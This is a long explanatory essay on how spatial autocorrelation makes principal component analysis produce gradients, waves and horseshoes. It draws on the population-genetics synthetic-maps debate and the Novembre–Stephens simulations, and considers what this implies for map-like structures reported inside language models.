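# Spatial autocorrelation artifacts in principal component analysis, and what they imply for maps found inside language models

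## What does a principal component plot show?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for summarising large tables of measurements. It re-expresses the data along new directions that are at right angles to one another and ordered by how much of the variance each captures. Analysts commonly plot only the first two or three. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, say that the method began with Pearson and Hotelling and became widely used decades later, as electronic computers spread. Geneticists now apply it to DNA, climate scientists to air pressure, neuroscientists to brain recordings, and AI researchers to the numbers inside language models.

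In many datasets analysed with PCA, each row has a position in space or time, such as a village on a map, a year on a timeline or a month in a cycle. Nearby rows are usually more alike than distant ones, and PCA then tends to produce gradients, waves, arches and map-like layouts, whatever process made the neighbours alike. Population geneticists learned this after some of them had interpreted such patterns as traces of ancient migrations. Researchers have since found similar patterns in language models, with months in a circle, historical years along a curve and cities arranged roughly as on a map. These patterns may likewise show only that the model represents neighbouring items similarly.

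### From a table to a plot

Four towns, A to D, are evenly spaced along a straight road. On Monday, air one degree warmer than usual covers only town A. By Tuesday it has reached B, and by Wednesday C. The first three columns of numbers below give each town's temperature in degrees above normal, and the last two give the PCA result.

| Town | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | PC1 score | PC2 score |
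|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.85 | 0.35 |

The towns are the items and the days are the features. We first centre the table by subtracting each column's mean (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75). Town A's row becomes (0.75, 0.5, 0.25) and town B's becomes (−0.25, 0.5, 0.25). We measure how similar two towns are by multiplying their centred rows day by day and adding up the products. The similarity is 0.125 for A and B, −0.375 for A and C, and −0.625 for A and D. The values for all pairs, including each town with itself, form a four-by-four similarity matrix K = XXᵀ, where X is the centred table.

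The next step is to find the eigenvectors of K. An eigenvector is a list of numbers u, here one per town, that K only rescales, so that Ku = λu. The eigenvalue λ measures how much variance lies along the corresponding direction. K has three eigenvalues above zero, 1.71, 0.50 and 0.29, which account for 68, 20 and 12 per cent of the variance. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the principal component (PC) scores, which are the towns' coordinates along the new directions.

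Textbooks usually start from the features instead. Jolliffe and Cadima look for the set of feature weights, called loadings, whose weighted sum has the largest possible variance, then for the next best set whose sum is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Both approaches give the same scores, but starting from K makes it clearer that the features matter only through the similarities they produce between items. If three thousand genes yielded the same K as the three days, the scores would stay the same. Starting from K also makes it clear that the number of items limits the number of components. Jolliffe and Cadima mention a genetic dataset with 59 individuals and 21,225 variables; after centring, at most 58 components can have any variance.

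Before this calculation, analysts make choices that affect the result. In the supplement to *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens centre the columns when the items are whole populations. When the items are individuals, they also divide each column by its standard deviation, so that no gene variant counts for more merely because it varies more.

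### Maps, arches and arbitrary signs

There are two common ways to display the scores. A PC map shows one component's scores at the items' real positions, as a heat map or contour plot. For the four towns, the map of PC1 is a steady slope from A to D, and the map of PC2 is high at both ends and low in the middle. The other way is to plot one component against another, which doesn't require positions. In this plot, the straight road appears as an arch, with A and D at its ends and B and C at the bend. Novembre and Stephens call this a "biplot", but statisticians usually use that word for a plot of both items and features, typically with items as points and features as arrows.

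Both displays leave out some information. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, two components account for over 95 per cent of the variance, so a flat plot loses little. In their example of winter air pressure at 1,008 grid points, the first two account for 34 per cent. The plot of the four towns is also slightly distorted. Each neighbouring pair differs on exactly one day, but the plot of PC1 against PC2 puts B and C 0.71 apart and A and B 0.87 apart, because the missing 12 per cent of the variance is not spread evenly among the pairs.

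Which end of a gradient comes out positive has no meaning, because if u satisfies the eigenvector equation then so does −u, and which one the software returns is arbitrary. The order of components is also unstable. Shields, DeSantis and colleagues, in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, looked at two pressure patterns over the South Pacific whose shares of variance differ by about one percentage point in observation-based data. Across repeated runs of climate models, the two patterns swapped order in 54 per cent of cases for one model, 93 per cent for another and never for a third. They warn that the exact percentages depend on how one samples the runs, but "the second component" need not refer to the same pattern from one dataset to the next.

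When two components have equal variance, any rotation of the pair is an equally valid PCA solution. On a square territory where similarity fades equally in all directions, a north–south gradient and an east–west gradient capture the same variance, so the angle of the first component depends on small chance differences in sampling. Novembre and Stephens ran ten simulations with identical, uniform migration, and the first component was a gradient every time, but its angle changed from run to run. In such a case, the direction of the gradient is not evidence of the direction people migrated.

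### When neighbours are alike

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby items to be more alike than distant ones, whether they are near in space, in time or in some other ordering. Temperature is a familiar example, particularly when measured as a departure from the local norm. A mountain village is colder than the town below it, but both tend to have unusually warm months at the same time. Hansen and Lebedeff (1987), in *Global trends of measured surface air temperature*, found that temperature changes at weather stations less than 1,000 kilometres apart were highly correlated at middle and high latitudes. The pseudonymous climate blogger Rabett (2018), in *Temperature Correlation Scale Over Time and Distance*, quotes correlations close to one for neighbouring stations and, on average, below 0.5 at about 1,200 kilometres.

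Climate scientists use this regularity to check temperature readings. NASA Earth Observatory's *The Data and the Details* describes a reading from Linyi, China, that put September 1932 at 5.3°C warmer than average. It could have been an isolated error, but some nearby stations were also exceptionally warm, so the analysts kept it.

A covariance kernel expresses this tendency as a function C(d), which gives the similarity of two items separated by distance d. One common form is C(d) = exp(−d/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. A single kernel fits only if similarity depends on the distance between two items and not on where they lie, a property called translation symmetry. Real data satisfy this approximately at best. Hansen and Lebedeff found that correlation falls off faster near the equator, so no single kernel fits the whole globe.

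The kernel for the four towns is the number of days on which two towns agree. Neighbours agree on two days, towns two stages apart on one, and the two end towns on none, so C(d) = 3 − d, where d is the number of stages between them. Filling a four-by-four matrix from this rule and centring its rows and columns gives exactly twice the K computed from the temperatures, so the two matrices have the same eigenvectors. Someone who knew where the towns lie and how quickly agreement falls with distance could therefore have drawn the arch without any temperature readings.

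In genetics, the corresponding pattern is called isolation by distance. People, animals and plants mostly mate and move locally, so genetic similarity declines with geographic distance. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) reports that this pattern occurs in many species and creates periodic shapes in PC maps, which analysts can mistake for signs of particular migrations.

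### Words and activations as rows of a table

Nothing in the calculation requires towns or genes.

| Items | Positions | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Towns | Along a road | Temperatures on different days |
| Populations | On a map | Frequencies of gene variants |
| Months | Around the year | Coordinates of word embeddings |
| Cities | On the globe | Coordinates of activations |

A static word embedding represents a word as a fixed vector, often of several hundred numbers. The word "May" gets the same vector whether it names a month or expresses permission. Programs such as word2vec learn these vectors from co-occurrence statistics, which measure how often pairs of words appear close together in text relative to chance.

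A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation, which changes with the surrounding text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes activations in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. There, an activation is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that the layers so far have added. To obtain a row for Paris, a researcher gives the model text that mentions Paris and records the activation at a chosen token and layer. Barez and colleagues trace the practice of running PCA on such vectors to Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow a small network's internal state as it processed a sentence word by word.

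Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply PCA to both kinds of vector, for calendar months, historical years and US states. For the months, their theory predicts components in pairs of equal variance, one a sine and the other a cosine of the time of year. Plotting the two against each other puts the months on a circle. Any rotation of the pair is equally valid, so whether January sits at the top or on the left of a plot has no meaning, but the order of the months around the circle does.

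Researchers also look for maps with a linear probe, a linear regression or classifier trained to read some property from activations. A probe for years, for instance, learns weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is close to the correct year when h is the activation for an event. The probe is trained on the correct years, whereas PCA uses only the activations. PCA also favours directions along which the items vary a lot, while a probe can use a direction with tiny variance if it predicts the property well. The two methods therefore provide different kinds of evidence for a map, and some studies combine them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), researchers trained probes to read from a model's activations how many characters the current line of text contained, with 150 possible counts. They then ran PCA on the 150 vectors of probe weights, and six components captured 82 per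 cent of the variance.

### What a map-like plot may support

Researchers use such plots to support three different claims, often without saying which.

The most modest reading of the plot is that the items really are arranged this way in the data. This is true of the four towns, since A resembles B more than it resembles D. Anyone can check this against the full table, which is worth doing when the plotted components account for only a third of the variance.

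The scores alone cannot support the stronger claim that a particular process produced the arrangement. In the example, warm air did advance along the road from A, as someone might conclude from the slope from A to D. But K would be the same if the days came in the opposite order, so that the warm air retreated towards A, or if the warm air entered from D's end. It would also be the same for three unrelated days in different months, with warmth reaching a different distance on each. Evidence for one of these histories has to come from elsewhere, such as the dates.

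The third claim is that the system uses the arrangement. This makes no sense for towns, but it is usually the interesting claim for a brain or a language model. A probe that reads latitude from activations establishes that the information is present, but not that any later step of the model's computation depends on it. Barez and colleagues therefore ask for causal relevance as well as prediction, meaning that changing the structure inside the model should change the related behaviour. A good explanation of where a shape came from doesn't rule out that the model uses it. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from the statistics of text, and they also hold that models use this kind of geometry when they compute.

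Writers use the word "artifact" in two senses, which has caused some confusion. In the first, the method creates a pattern that the data do not contain. PC2 for the four towns is high at both ends and low in the middle, but the ends were never both warm on a day when the middle was cool, so it would be a mistake to read PC2 as a weather pattern that occurred. Dyer and Kording (2023) use this sense in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* when they describe PCA producing "hallucinated structure", such as oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time.

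In the other sense, the pattern is real but is weak evidence about its cause. The slope from A to D is an example, because the towns do differ in that order but several histories would have produced it. Dyer and Kording make this point too, writing that any result of such methods is "compatible with a large family of potential realities". Going back to the raw table is enough to expose a pattern of the first sort, but the only remedy for the second is to work out what the other candidate processes would have produced.

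## What did geneticists read into their maps, and what did simulations show?

By the 1970s archaeologists knew roughly when farming had reached each part of Europe. It began in the Near East about 10,000 years ago and advanced by around one kilometre a year. But they could not determine from tools and seeds whether farmers had moved or hunter-gatherers had copied their neighbours. Menozzi, Piazza and Cavalli-Sforza (1978), in *Synthetic maps of human gene frequencies in Europeans*, looked for the answer in genes, because the spread of farming would have left a genetic trace if farmers had moved and had children along the way, but not if hunter-gatherers had only copied the technique.

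Geneticists expected the spread of farmers to leave a gradient in gene frequencies. Suppose a gene variant had a frequency of 80 per cent among the first farmers and 20 per cent among hunter-gatherers. Farming groups repeatedly grew, moved a short distance and absorbed some of the locals. If the first farmers' share of ancestry fell from 100 per cent to 75, 50 and 25 along the route, the variant's frequency would fall from 80 per cent to 65, 50 and 35.

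Any single gene can vary for its own reasons, so Menozzi and colleagues combined 38 variants from ten loci (positions in the genome). The data came from many separate surveys, and no population had figures for all 38. The researchers therefore mapped each variant's frequency across Europe and the Near East, using interpolation to estimate values at unsampled places from surrounding samples. They read each map at 400 grid points, which gave them a complete table with 400 rows and 38 columns. They ran PCA on this table and called the resulting PC maps synthetic maps.

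The first component, which explained 27 per cent of the variance, formed a gradient from the Near East towards Britain and Scandinavia, resembling the archaeologists' map of when farming arrived. Menozzi and colleagues concluded that farmers themselves had migrated, a process known as demic diffusion. They also considered natural selection, but thought that climate, the most likely selective force, would have produced a north–south gradient. They were more cautious about the third component, which suggested a movement out of what is now Ukraine, and wanted more data to rule out a statistical artifact. The maps appeared on the cover of *Science*, according to *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history*, a later review of the genetic evidence.

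### One component, one migration

Geneticists interpreted their maps more boldly as they produced more of them. Cavalli-Sforza, Menozzi and Piazza published synthetic maps for every inhabited continent in their 1994 book *The History and Geography of Human Genes*. Shortly before the book appeared, Piazza explained how the group interpreted the maps in a talk to forensic scientists titled *History and Geography of Human Genes*. He said that different components could separate expansions that had started at different times and places, and that the variance a component captured depended on how much the newcomers had differed genetically from the people already there.

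Geneticists used this rule to give each leading component in Europe its own explanation. They attributed the first to the farmers from the Near East, and its scores had a correlation of 90 per cent with the dates when farming arrived. Piazza attributed the second, a north–south gradient, partly to climate and partly to people related to speakers of Uralic languages, such as the Sami. The third was centred between the Dnieper and Volga rivers, where archaeologists place the origin of the Kurgan culture. The people of this culture were steppe herders, named after their burial mounds and often credited with spreading Indo-European languages. The book linked the fourth to Greek expansion around the Mediterranean. In *Genetic and Cultural Diversity in Europe* (1997), Cavalli-Sforza matched the five leading European patterns to expansions already known from archaeology, linguistics or history.

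These stories relied heavily on evidence from outside the maps. On the world map the extremes of the first component were Africa and Australia, and Piazza acknowledged that the map could not show which was the starting point. Archaeological evidence established that it was Africa. The third component for Asia had an apparent centre in Japan, which he took as a strong indication that people had spread from there. The component gave no date for this expansion. He dated it to about 4,000 years ago because a survey of archaeological sites put a peak in Japan's population at that time.

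Piazza also cited earlier simulations in which PCA had separated several expansions that the group had put into an artificial population. The simulations supported the view that an expansion can leave a gradient. But inferring an expansion from a gradient also requires knowing what PCA returns when there was no expansion.

### The dispute over interpolation

The first prominent statistical criticism targeted the step that filled the gaps in the table. In *A Problem with Synthetic Maps*, Sokal, Oden and Thomson (1999) argued from first principles and from real and simulated data that the maps were subject to large errors. They reported that a geographic trend could appear when the data were spatially random.

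Interpolation can create spatial autocorrelation, and PCA then finds structure in it. Suppose the frequencies of many variants are independent between two sampling sites, and two grid points lie a quarter and halfway along the line from one site to the other. Linear interpolation gives the first grid point three quarters of the near site's value plus a quarter of the far site's, and gives the midpoint half of each. Across the variants, the values at the two grid points have a correlation of 0.89, although the values at the two sites are uncorrelated.

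Rendine, Piazza, Menozzi and Cavalli-Sforza replied in the same issue of *Human Biology* (Volume 71, Issue 1, 1999). They objected that Sokal and colleagues had used an "extremely irregular" sampling scheme, according to Elhaik's *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* (2022). Elhaik, himself a severe critic of PCA in genetics, adds that Sokal's group did not doubt the history the maps were supposed to illustrate.

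The objection has some merit, since how much interpolation distorts a map depends on where the samples lie. But the original data were far from regular. The surveys behind the 1978 maps probably covered about 870 places for the ABO blood groups and only about 70 for one of the proteins. Sokal and colleagues disputed the reply later that year in a *Letter to the Editor* (1999), listed in Medline as "Problems with synthetic maps remain". The journal later reprinted their original paper with a commentary by Novembre (2012).

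This dispute was about a pattern that principal component analysis adds to the data. If interpolation had been the only problem, complete and evenly spaced samples would have fixed it.

### Simulations with no expansion

In 2008 Novembre and Stephens published simulations with complete, evenly spaced samples, and the gradients still appeared. They used a stepping-stone model, which divides a territory into local groups, called demes, that exchange migrants only with their neighbours. The migration rate is constant over time and the same everywhere. No group colonises empty land or expands at another's expense. The population is at equilibrium, so all its geographic structure comes from the balance between local migration and genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next.

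In their main simulation, Novembre and Stephens used a square lattice of 31 by 31 demes and sampled a 15 by 15 grid of them at 500 loci, each simulated independently. They set migration at 4Nm = 0.1, where N is the size of a deme and m is the fraction of it made up of new migrants each generation. This rate is low enough for drift to make distant demes genetically quite different. They ran PCA on the variant frequencies in the 225 sampled demes, centring each column as Cavalli-Sforza's group had done.

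The simulations repeatedly produced the same four shapes. PC1 was a gradient across the square, and PC2 was a gradient at right angles to it. PC3 was usually a saddle, high in two opposite corners and low in the other two. PC4 was usually a mound or, with the sign reversed, a bowl. These are the lowest-frequency cosine waves that fit on a square, and they result from how similarity declines with distance, regardless of how the genes spread.

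| Component | Simulation without expansions | Reading for Europe | Reading for Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | Gradient | Farmers from the Near East | Farming spreading east from the Near East |
| PC2 | Gradient at right angles to PC1 | Uralic speakers, cold climate | North–south gradient, no migration named by Piazza |
| PC3 | Saddle | Kurgan herders from the steppe | Expansion from Japan |
| PC4 | Mound or bowl | Greek expansion | – |

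Novembre and Stephens scanned and recoloured thirteen maps of Africa, Asia and Europe from the 1994 book to compare them with these shapes. They reversed the colours of five to make the similarities easier to see, which is legitimate because the sign of a component is arbitrary. The comparison is visual and more convincing for some maps than for others. Piazza described Asia's first two components as a strong west–east gradient and an almost perfect north–south one, which is what the simulation predicts. He described the third European component as having a single centre north of the Black Sea, which is less obviously a saddle.

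The two perpendicular gradients were the first two components in all ten repeat runs, but the later components were less consistent. In one run the mound was the fifth component instead of the fourth, and such swaps were more common when Novembre and Stephens used fewer individuals or loci.

They also simulated a one-dimensional habitat, a line of 100 demes, with 50 individuals typed at 1,000 loci and 4Nm = 1. PC1 changed steadily from one end of the line to the other. PC2 tracked distance from the middle, so plotting the two against each other gave a horseshoe, like the arch of the four towns. When they raised 4Nm to 100, the waves became noisier, especially in the later components. More migration makes the genetic differences between places smaller, so the same number of loci estimates them less accurately.

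### How sampling and geography bend the waves

Real surveys are seldom even, so Novembre and Stephens also sampled the line unevenly. In one run they took 500 individuals, mostly from the middle of the habitat, with a smaller excess at one end. The components were still recognisable as waves, but they were stretched and lopsided. A geneticist who saw only these components might look for a historical event to explain a distortion caused by the sampling plan.

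A gap in the sampling had a larger effect. In this simulation, 22 individuals came from the first ten demes and 28 from the last ten, with none from the eighty demes in between. PC1 separated the sample into two groups, as if they were distinct populations. PC2 was a gradient within the larger group, PC3 was a gradient within the smaller one, and the next two components measured distance from the centre of each. The model contained no barrier along the line, but someone given only the plot could easily have inferred one.

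In another simulation on the square, migration was ten times as frequent north–south as east–west. The four standard shapes disappeared, though the components were still clearly waves. PC2 became a wave with two high ends and a low middle, or the reverse, running in the same direction as the first gradient rather than perpendicular to it.

The shape of the habitat can have the same effect. On a long, narrow habitat, PCA produces a second wave along the length before it produces a first wave across the width. With equal migration in all directions, this happens once the length is more than roughly twice the width. Making migration ten times rarer in one direction is roughly equivalent to stretching the habitat in that direction by the square root of ten, about three, which is enough to explain the missing perpendicular gradient. Here, slow migration in one direction is all that produces a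 map with two high ends and a low middle, though the map looks like a record of two separate source populations.

### Greenish warblers

Novembre and Stephens tested whether the shapes from their tidy simulated populations would also appear in data from wild animals. They used the greenish warbler, a small songbird whose populations form a ring around the Tibetan plateau. The western and eastern forms meet in Siberia but do not mate there. Genes can pass between them only the long way round, through a narrow band of populations to the south, so the ring is genetically a bent line with two ends.

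Irwin and colleagues had typed 62 genetic markers in 105 birds from 26 sites. Novembre and Stephens left out five sites that were not on the central ring, fitted an ellipse to the other 21, and used distance along it as each bird's position. PC1 followed that position, and PC2 followed distance from the middle of the range. The two formed a horseshoe when plotted against each other. If the birds had mated all the way around the ring, we would expect a shape closer to a closed loop.

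PC3 had no clear relation to geography and mainly captured differences among birds from eastern Siberia. The later components looked like noise, as they did in simulations with few loci and individuals. A small dataset should therefore show a gradient and perhaps an arch, but little of the rest of the series. The result fits isolation by distance, which Irwin and colleagues had also argued for, but it cannot rule out past expansions, because we don't know the warblers' history as we know a simulation's.

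### When two maps match

Much of the argument for migrations came from similarities between maps. In 2007 Linz and colleagues reported that the principal component gradients across Europe for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that lives in the human stomach, strongly resembled those that Cavalli-Sforza's group had found in people. Linz and colleagues took this as part of their evidence that the bacterium had travelled with its human hosts.

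Novembre and Stephens pointed out that two species can produce similar maps without having shared any migrations. Their ten repeat simulations had independent histories, yet about 10 of the 45 possible pairs matched on both PC1 and PC2, and four runs had a first gradient from north-west to south-east. When two maps match on PC1, their agreement on PC2 adds little, because PC2 is at right angles to PC1 and so the second gradients line up too. This objection does not apply to Linz and colleagues' other evidence, which included a decline in the bacterium's genetic diversity with distance from east Africa.

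Piazza's correlation of 90 per cent between the first European component and the dates of farming is open to the same doubt. Across an evenly sampled square, the correlation between two straight gradients equals the cosine of the angle between them, so a correlation of 0.9 only requires them to point within 26 degrees of each other. Because the sign of PC1 is arbitrary, a gradient in a random direction would correlate at least this strongly 29 per cent of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, since Europe is not a square and the dates do not form a perfect slope, but it is far higher than most people would guess for a 90 per cent correlation.

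Piazza described another match, in which maps of ten skull measurements from prehistoric Europe showed an east–west gradient very similar to the third genetic component. He suggested that migration from the steppes or some unidentified effect of the environment could explain it. Two unrelated traits could also match by chance if both vary smoothly across the same continent.

In later work, Cavalli-Sforza's group corrected some of their comparisons for spatial autocorrelation. The correlations behind their reading of the second component were then no longer significantly different from zero, but the association between the third component and the steppe herders remained significant. A significant result after this correction is much better evidence for a migration than the shape of the map, because the test checks whether the match is closer than smoothness alone would make it.

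### What Novembre and Stephens concluded

They found that the gradients and waves in the published maps resembled mathematical artifacts that arise generally when PCA is applied to spatial data, so the patterns did not necessarily reflect specific migrations. This conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. In the accompanying commentary *Principal component analysis of genetic data*, Reich, Price and Patterson (2008) likewise wrote that the gradients "may in fact have other interpretations".

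Cavalli-Sforza, who had reviewed the paper before publication, criticised it in a 2010 interview. Novembre and Stephens (2010) replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that they found PCA incredibly useful and did not wish to condemn it. They agreed with him that many of their simulations were simple, but said they had kept them simple deliberately to show that waves arise even under the simplest conditions. They did not believe that human history had been simple or free of large migrations, but argued that a gradient or wave "should not be regarded as a footprint specific to such events".

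They also wrote that their work did not rule out an expansion of farmers in Europe. The simulations showed that local migration is enough to produce gradients, but could not show whether it was all that happened in Europe. Still, if a gradient appears in ten runs out of ten without an expansion, then finding a gradient in Europe is hardly evidence for an expansion.

Even when an expansion did occur, the direction of a gradient does not reliably show where the expansion began. François and colleagues simulated farmers spreading across Europe and interbreeding to varying degrees with the hunter-gatherers they met. The gradients often ran perpendicular to the direction of the expansion, according to *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, a review of such methods.

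DNA from ancient skeletons eventually decided the matter. It confirmed that farmers had moved into Europe from the Near East and that herders from the steppe had followed some 5,000 years ago, two of the movements that Cavalli-Sforza's group had proposed.

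## Why does smooth data produce gradients, waves and horseshoes?

Gradients and waves appeared repeatedly in the simulations, even though the simulated populations never expanded. Novembre and Stephens traced these patterns to a matrix property that time-series analysts had known about for decades. If items are evenly spaced and their similarity depends only on the distance between them, the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are sine and cosine waves, or nearly so. The underlying data, whether genes or temperatures, affect only how much variance each wave explains.

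### Twelve points on a ring

The result is exact on a ring, because a ring has no edges. Take twelve evenly spaced points, like the hours on a clock face, and let the similarity of two points be 0.5^d, where d is the smallest number of steps between them. Each point has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours, 0.25 with the points two steps away, and so on down to 0.016 with the point opposite.

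The first row of the similarity matrix K lists these numbers from point 1 onwards. Each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. A matrix with this pattern is circulant.

To apply K to a list of values, one per point, we pick a point, multiply every point's value by its similarity to the one we picked, and add up the products. Suppose the values form a cosine wave, so that point i has the value cos(θi), where θ is the angle by which the wave advances at each step. The two points d steps away on either side then have values that add up neatly:

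cos(θ(i + d)) + cos(θ(i − d)) = 2 cos(θd) · cos(θi)

The right-hand side is the point's own value, cos(θi), times a number that is the same for every point. This is true at every distance, so the whole sum is also the point's own value times a fixed number. K has changed the height of the wave but not its shape, so the wave is an eigenvector. The fixed number is its eigenvalue:

λ = 1 + 2(0.5 cos θ + 0.25 cos 2θ + 0.125 cos 3θ + 0.0625 cos 4θ + 0.03125 cos 5θ) + 0.015625 cos 6θ

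The last term is not doubled because each point has only one opposite. The wave must also repeat after twelve steps, so θ = 30k degrees, where the frequency k is the number of cycles the wave completes around the ring. Sine waves obey the same rule, so frequencies 1 to 5 each have two eigenvectors, a cosine and a sine, with equal eigenvalues. Frequency 0 is a constant, and frequency 6 alternates between high and low from one point to the next.

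| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Number of components | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | 1 | removed |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 2 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% |

Centring removes the constant and leaves the other waves unchanged, because each already averages zero. The top two components are therefore a sine and a cosine of frequency 1. Plotting one against the other puts the twelve points on a perfect circle in the right order. Karkada and colleagues use the same symmetry to explain the circle of months.

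The plot makes the data look more neatly circular than they are. On the plot, opposite points are nearly four times as far apart as neighbours. In the full table, the squared distance between two points is 2 − 2 × 0.5^d, so neighbours are 1 apart and opposite points only 1.4 apart. The 56 per cent of the variance that the plot leaves out makes all the points almost equally distant from one another.

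Replacing 0.5 with another number, or using any other rule based only on separation, gives the same waves with different eigenvalues. If similarity faded to 0.8 of its value at each step, the first pair would hold 67 per cent of the variance, and if it faded to 0.2, the pair would hold 26 per cent. With no similarity between different points, any two components would hold 18 per cent, and no wave would rank above another.

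### Why the slow waves come first

Applying K to a list of values blurs them, mixing each point's value with those of its neighbours. This hardly changes a slow wave, because neighbouring points already have similar values, but it nearly wipes out a fast wave, because the highs and lows cancel. In the formula for λ, the immediate neighbours contribute +0.87 to the eigenvalue of frequency 1 and −1 to that of frequency 6.

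We can reach the same conclusion from the features. Each column of the table is a curve around the ring. If neighbours are alike, these curves are smooth, and smooth curves consist mostly of slow waves. PCA ranks directions by variance, so the slow waves come first.

In a 2023 paper, Shinn called such waves "phantom oscillations" because PCA can return them from data that do not oscillate. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of neural networks trained on nuclear physics, summarises how to recognise them: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The study argues that its own networks do not fit this description. Those networks represented each number of protons by a vector, and the first two principal components of the vectors separated odd numbers from even ones.

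That argument is reasonable. An odd–even split is the highest-frequency wave possible on a row of whole numbers, so it would be the last component if similarity faded with distance. For it to be among the first components, numbers two apart must be more alike than neighbours. The study also mentions periodicity in the same plot, but that is weaker evidence because smooth data produce periodic components too.

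### Cutting the ring

Most real items lie on a line with two ends. If they are evenly spaced and similarity depends only on separation, K is a Toeplitz matrix, in which every entry depends only on how far it is from the diagonal. The identity for the cosine wave holds only if there is a point on both sides at each distance. Near an end, one of these points is missing, so the waves are no longer exact cosines.

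If we cut the ring between points 12 and 1 and count steps along the line, the two end points, which used to be neighbours, are eleven steps apart. The components no longer come in equal pairs, and the first two hold 24 and 18 per cent of the variance. The first component is a sine wave that crosses zero at the middle of the line. From point 7 to point 12 its scores are 0.12, 0.33, 0.49, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.40, and points 6 to 1 have the same scores with a minus sign.

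Point 10 has the highest PC1 score. An end point has close neighbours on only one side, so the sum that determines its score is smaller. Sorting the points by PC1 would put point 12 between points 8 and 9. On a plot of PC1 against PC2, the points form a horseshoe with its ends turned inwards. The order along the curve is still correct, so reading the order from the curve is safer than reading it from PC1.

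The ends turn in less when similarity fades slowly compared with the length of the line. The waves then approach those of the discrete cosine transform, a standard set of waves in signal processing. For n points, wave k has the value cos(πk(i − ½)/n) at point i. Wave 1 is a slope that flattens towards the ends, and wave 2 is high at both ends and low in the middle. The four towns on the road fit this formula exactly, with PC1 scores of 0.85 and 0.35 in the same ratio as cos 22.5° and cos 67.5°.

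In the simulations by Novembre and Stephens, similarity depended on position as well as distance, even though migration was the same everywhere. Individuals near either end of the line were more alike than individuals the same distance apart in the middle. The waves still appeared, so the matrix does not have to match the ideal exactly.

### From a line to a map

On a rectangular grid, each component is approximately a wave along one side multiplied by a wave along the other. The two slowest waves each go through half a cycle, one from west to east and the other from north to south, and are constant in the other direction. These are the two perpendicular gradients in the simulations.

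Plotting the two gradients against each other puts every place roughly in its correct position on the map, perhaps rotated or flipped. Places near the edges crowd together because the cosine flattens there. For this map to appear, similarity only has to fade with distance at about the same rate in every direction. The table does not need a column for latitude, longitude or anything correlated with a compass direction.

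Three waves with similar variances come next. One is a saddle, the product of the two gradients. The other two are full cycles, one along each side of the square. Their sum is a bowl, or a mound if the sign is flipped, and their difference is a second saddle, turned by 45 degrees. The similar variances are probably why the mound ranked fifth in one of the ten simulated histories.

The JPEG format for photographs depends on the same fact. PCA would give the most efficient set of patterns for compressing a picture, but each picture would need its own set. Novembre and Stephens note that two-dimensional cosine waves come so close to the PCA patterns that JPEG can use one fixed set for every picture. Dyer and Kording cite a 1992 paper by Hancock, Baddeley and Smith, who ran PCA on natural images and obtained Fourier components. The same waves suit pictures of forests and faces, so we learn very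 little about what a dataset depicts by finding them in it.

### Horseshoes in ecology and Congress

Researchers in several fields found the horseshoe independently. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, trace its discovery to Kendall, who was working on seriation, the ordering of archaeological finds by date. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect. Ecologists see it when they compare sites by their species or conditions. Dufrêne and Legendre recorded the presence or absence of ecological factors in ten-kilometre squares across Belgium and found "an extraordinary horseshoe effect" that closely followed altitude. In Palmer's data on species around Boomer Lake, the horseshoe followed distance from the water.

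The four towns show why a straight gradient bends. Neighbouring towns differ on one day, so they are 1 apart in the full table. Towns two stages apart differ on two days, so by Pythagoras they are √2 (1.41) apart. The end towns differ on three days and are √3 (1.73) apart. On a straight line these distances would be 1, 2 and 3. The path bends because each stage of the road changes a different column of the table, which puts a right angle between one stage and the next.

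Species have the same effect as days. As altitude increases, one species disappears and another appears. Once two sites share no species, presence-absence data can't record any greater difference between them. The measured distance therefore stops growing while the difference in altitude continues to grow, which bends the line of sites into a horseshoe.

Diaconis and colleagues worked out the exact shape for evenly spaced points on a line from 0 to 1, with a dissimilarity of 1 − exp(−d). They used multidimensional scaling, which reconstructs positions from dissimilarities. In this case it gives the same components as PCA with the kernel exp(−d). For a point at position x and a large number of points, the first two components are approximately

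PC1: sin(3.67(x − ½)), with eigenvalue 0.07

PC2: cos(6.39(x − ½)), with eigenvalue 0.02

These eigenvalues correspond to about 52 and 18 per cent of the variance. For pure cosine waves, PC2 is a quadratic function of PC1, since cos 2φ = 2 cos²φ − 1, and the plot is a parabola. Writers sometimes describe PC2 this way more generally, but the description doesn't fit these two components. The PC1 sine turns back towards zero over the last 7 per cent of the line at each end, so a single PC1 score can go with two different PC2 scores.

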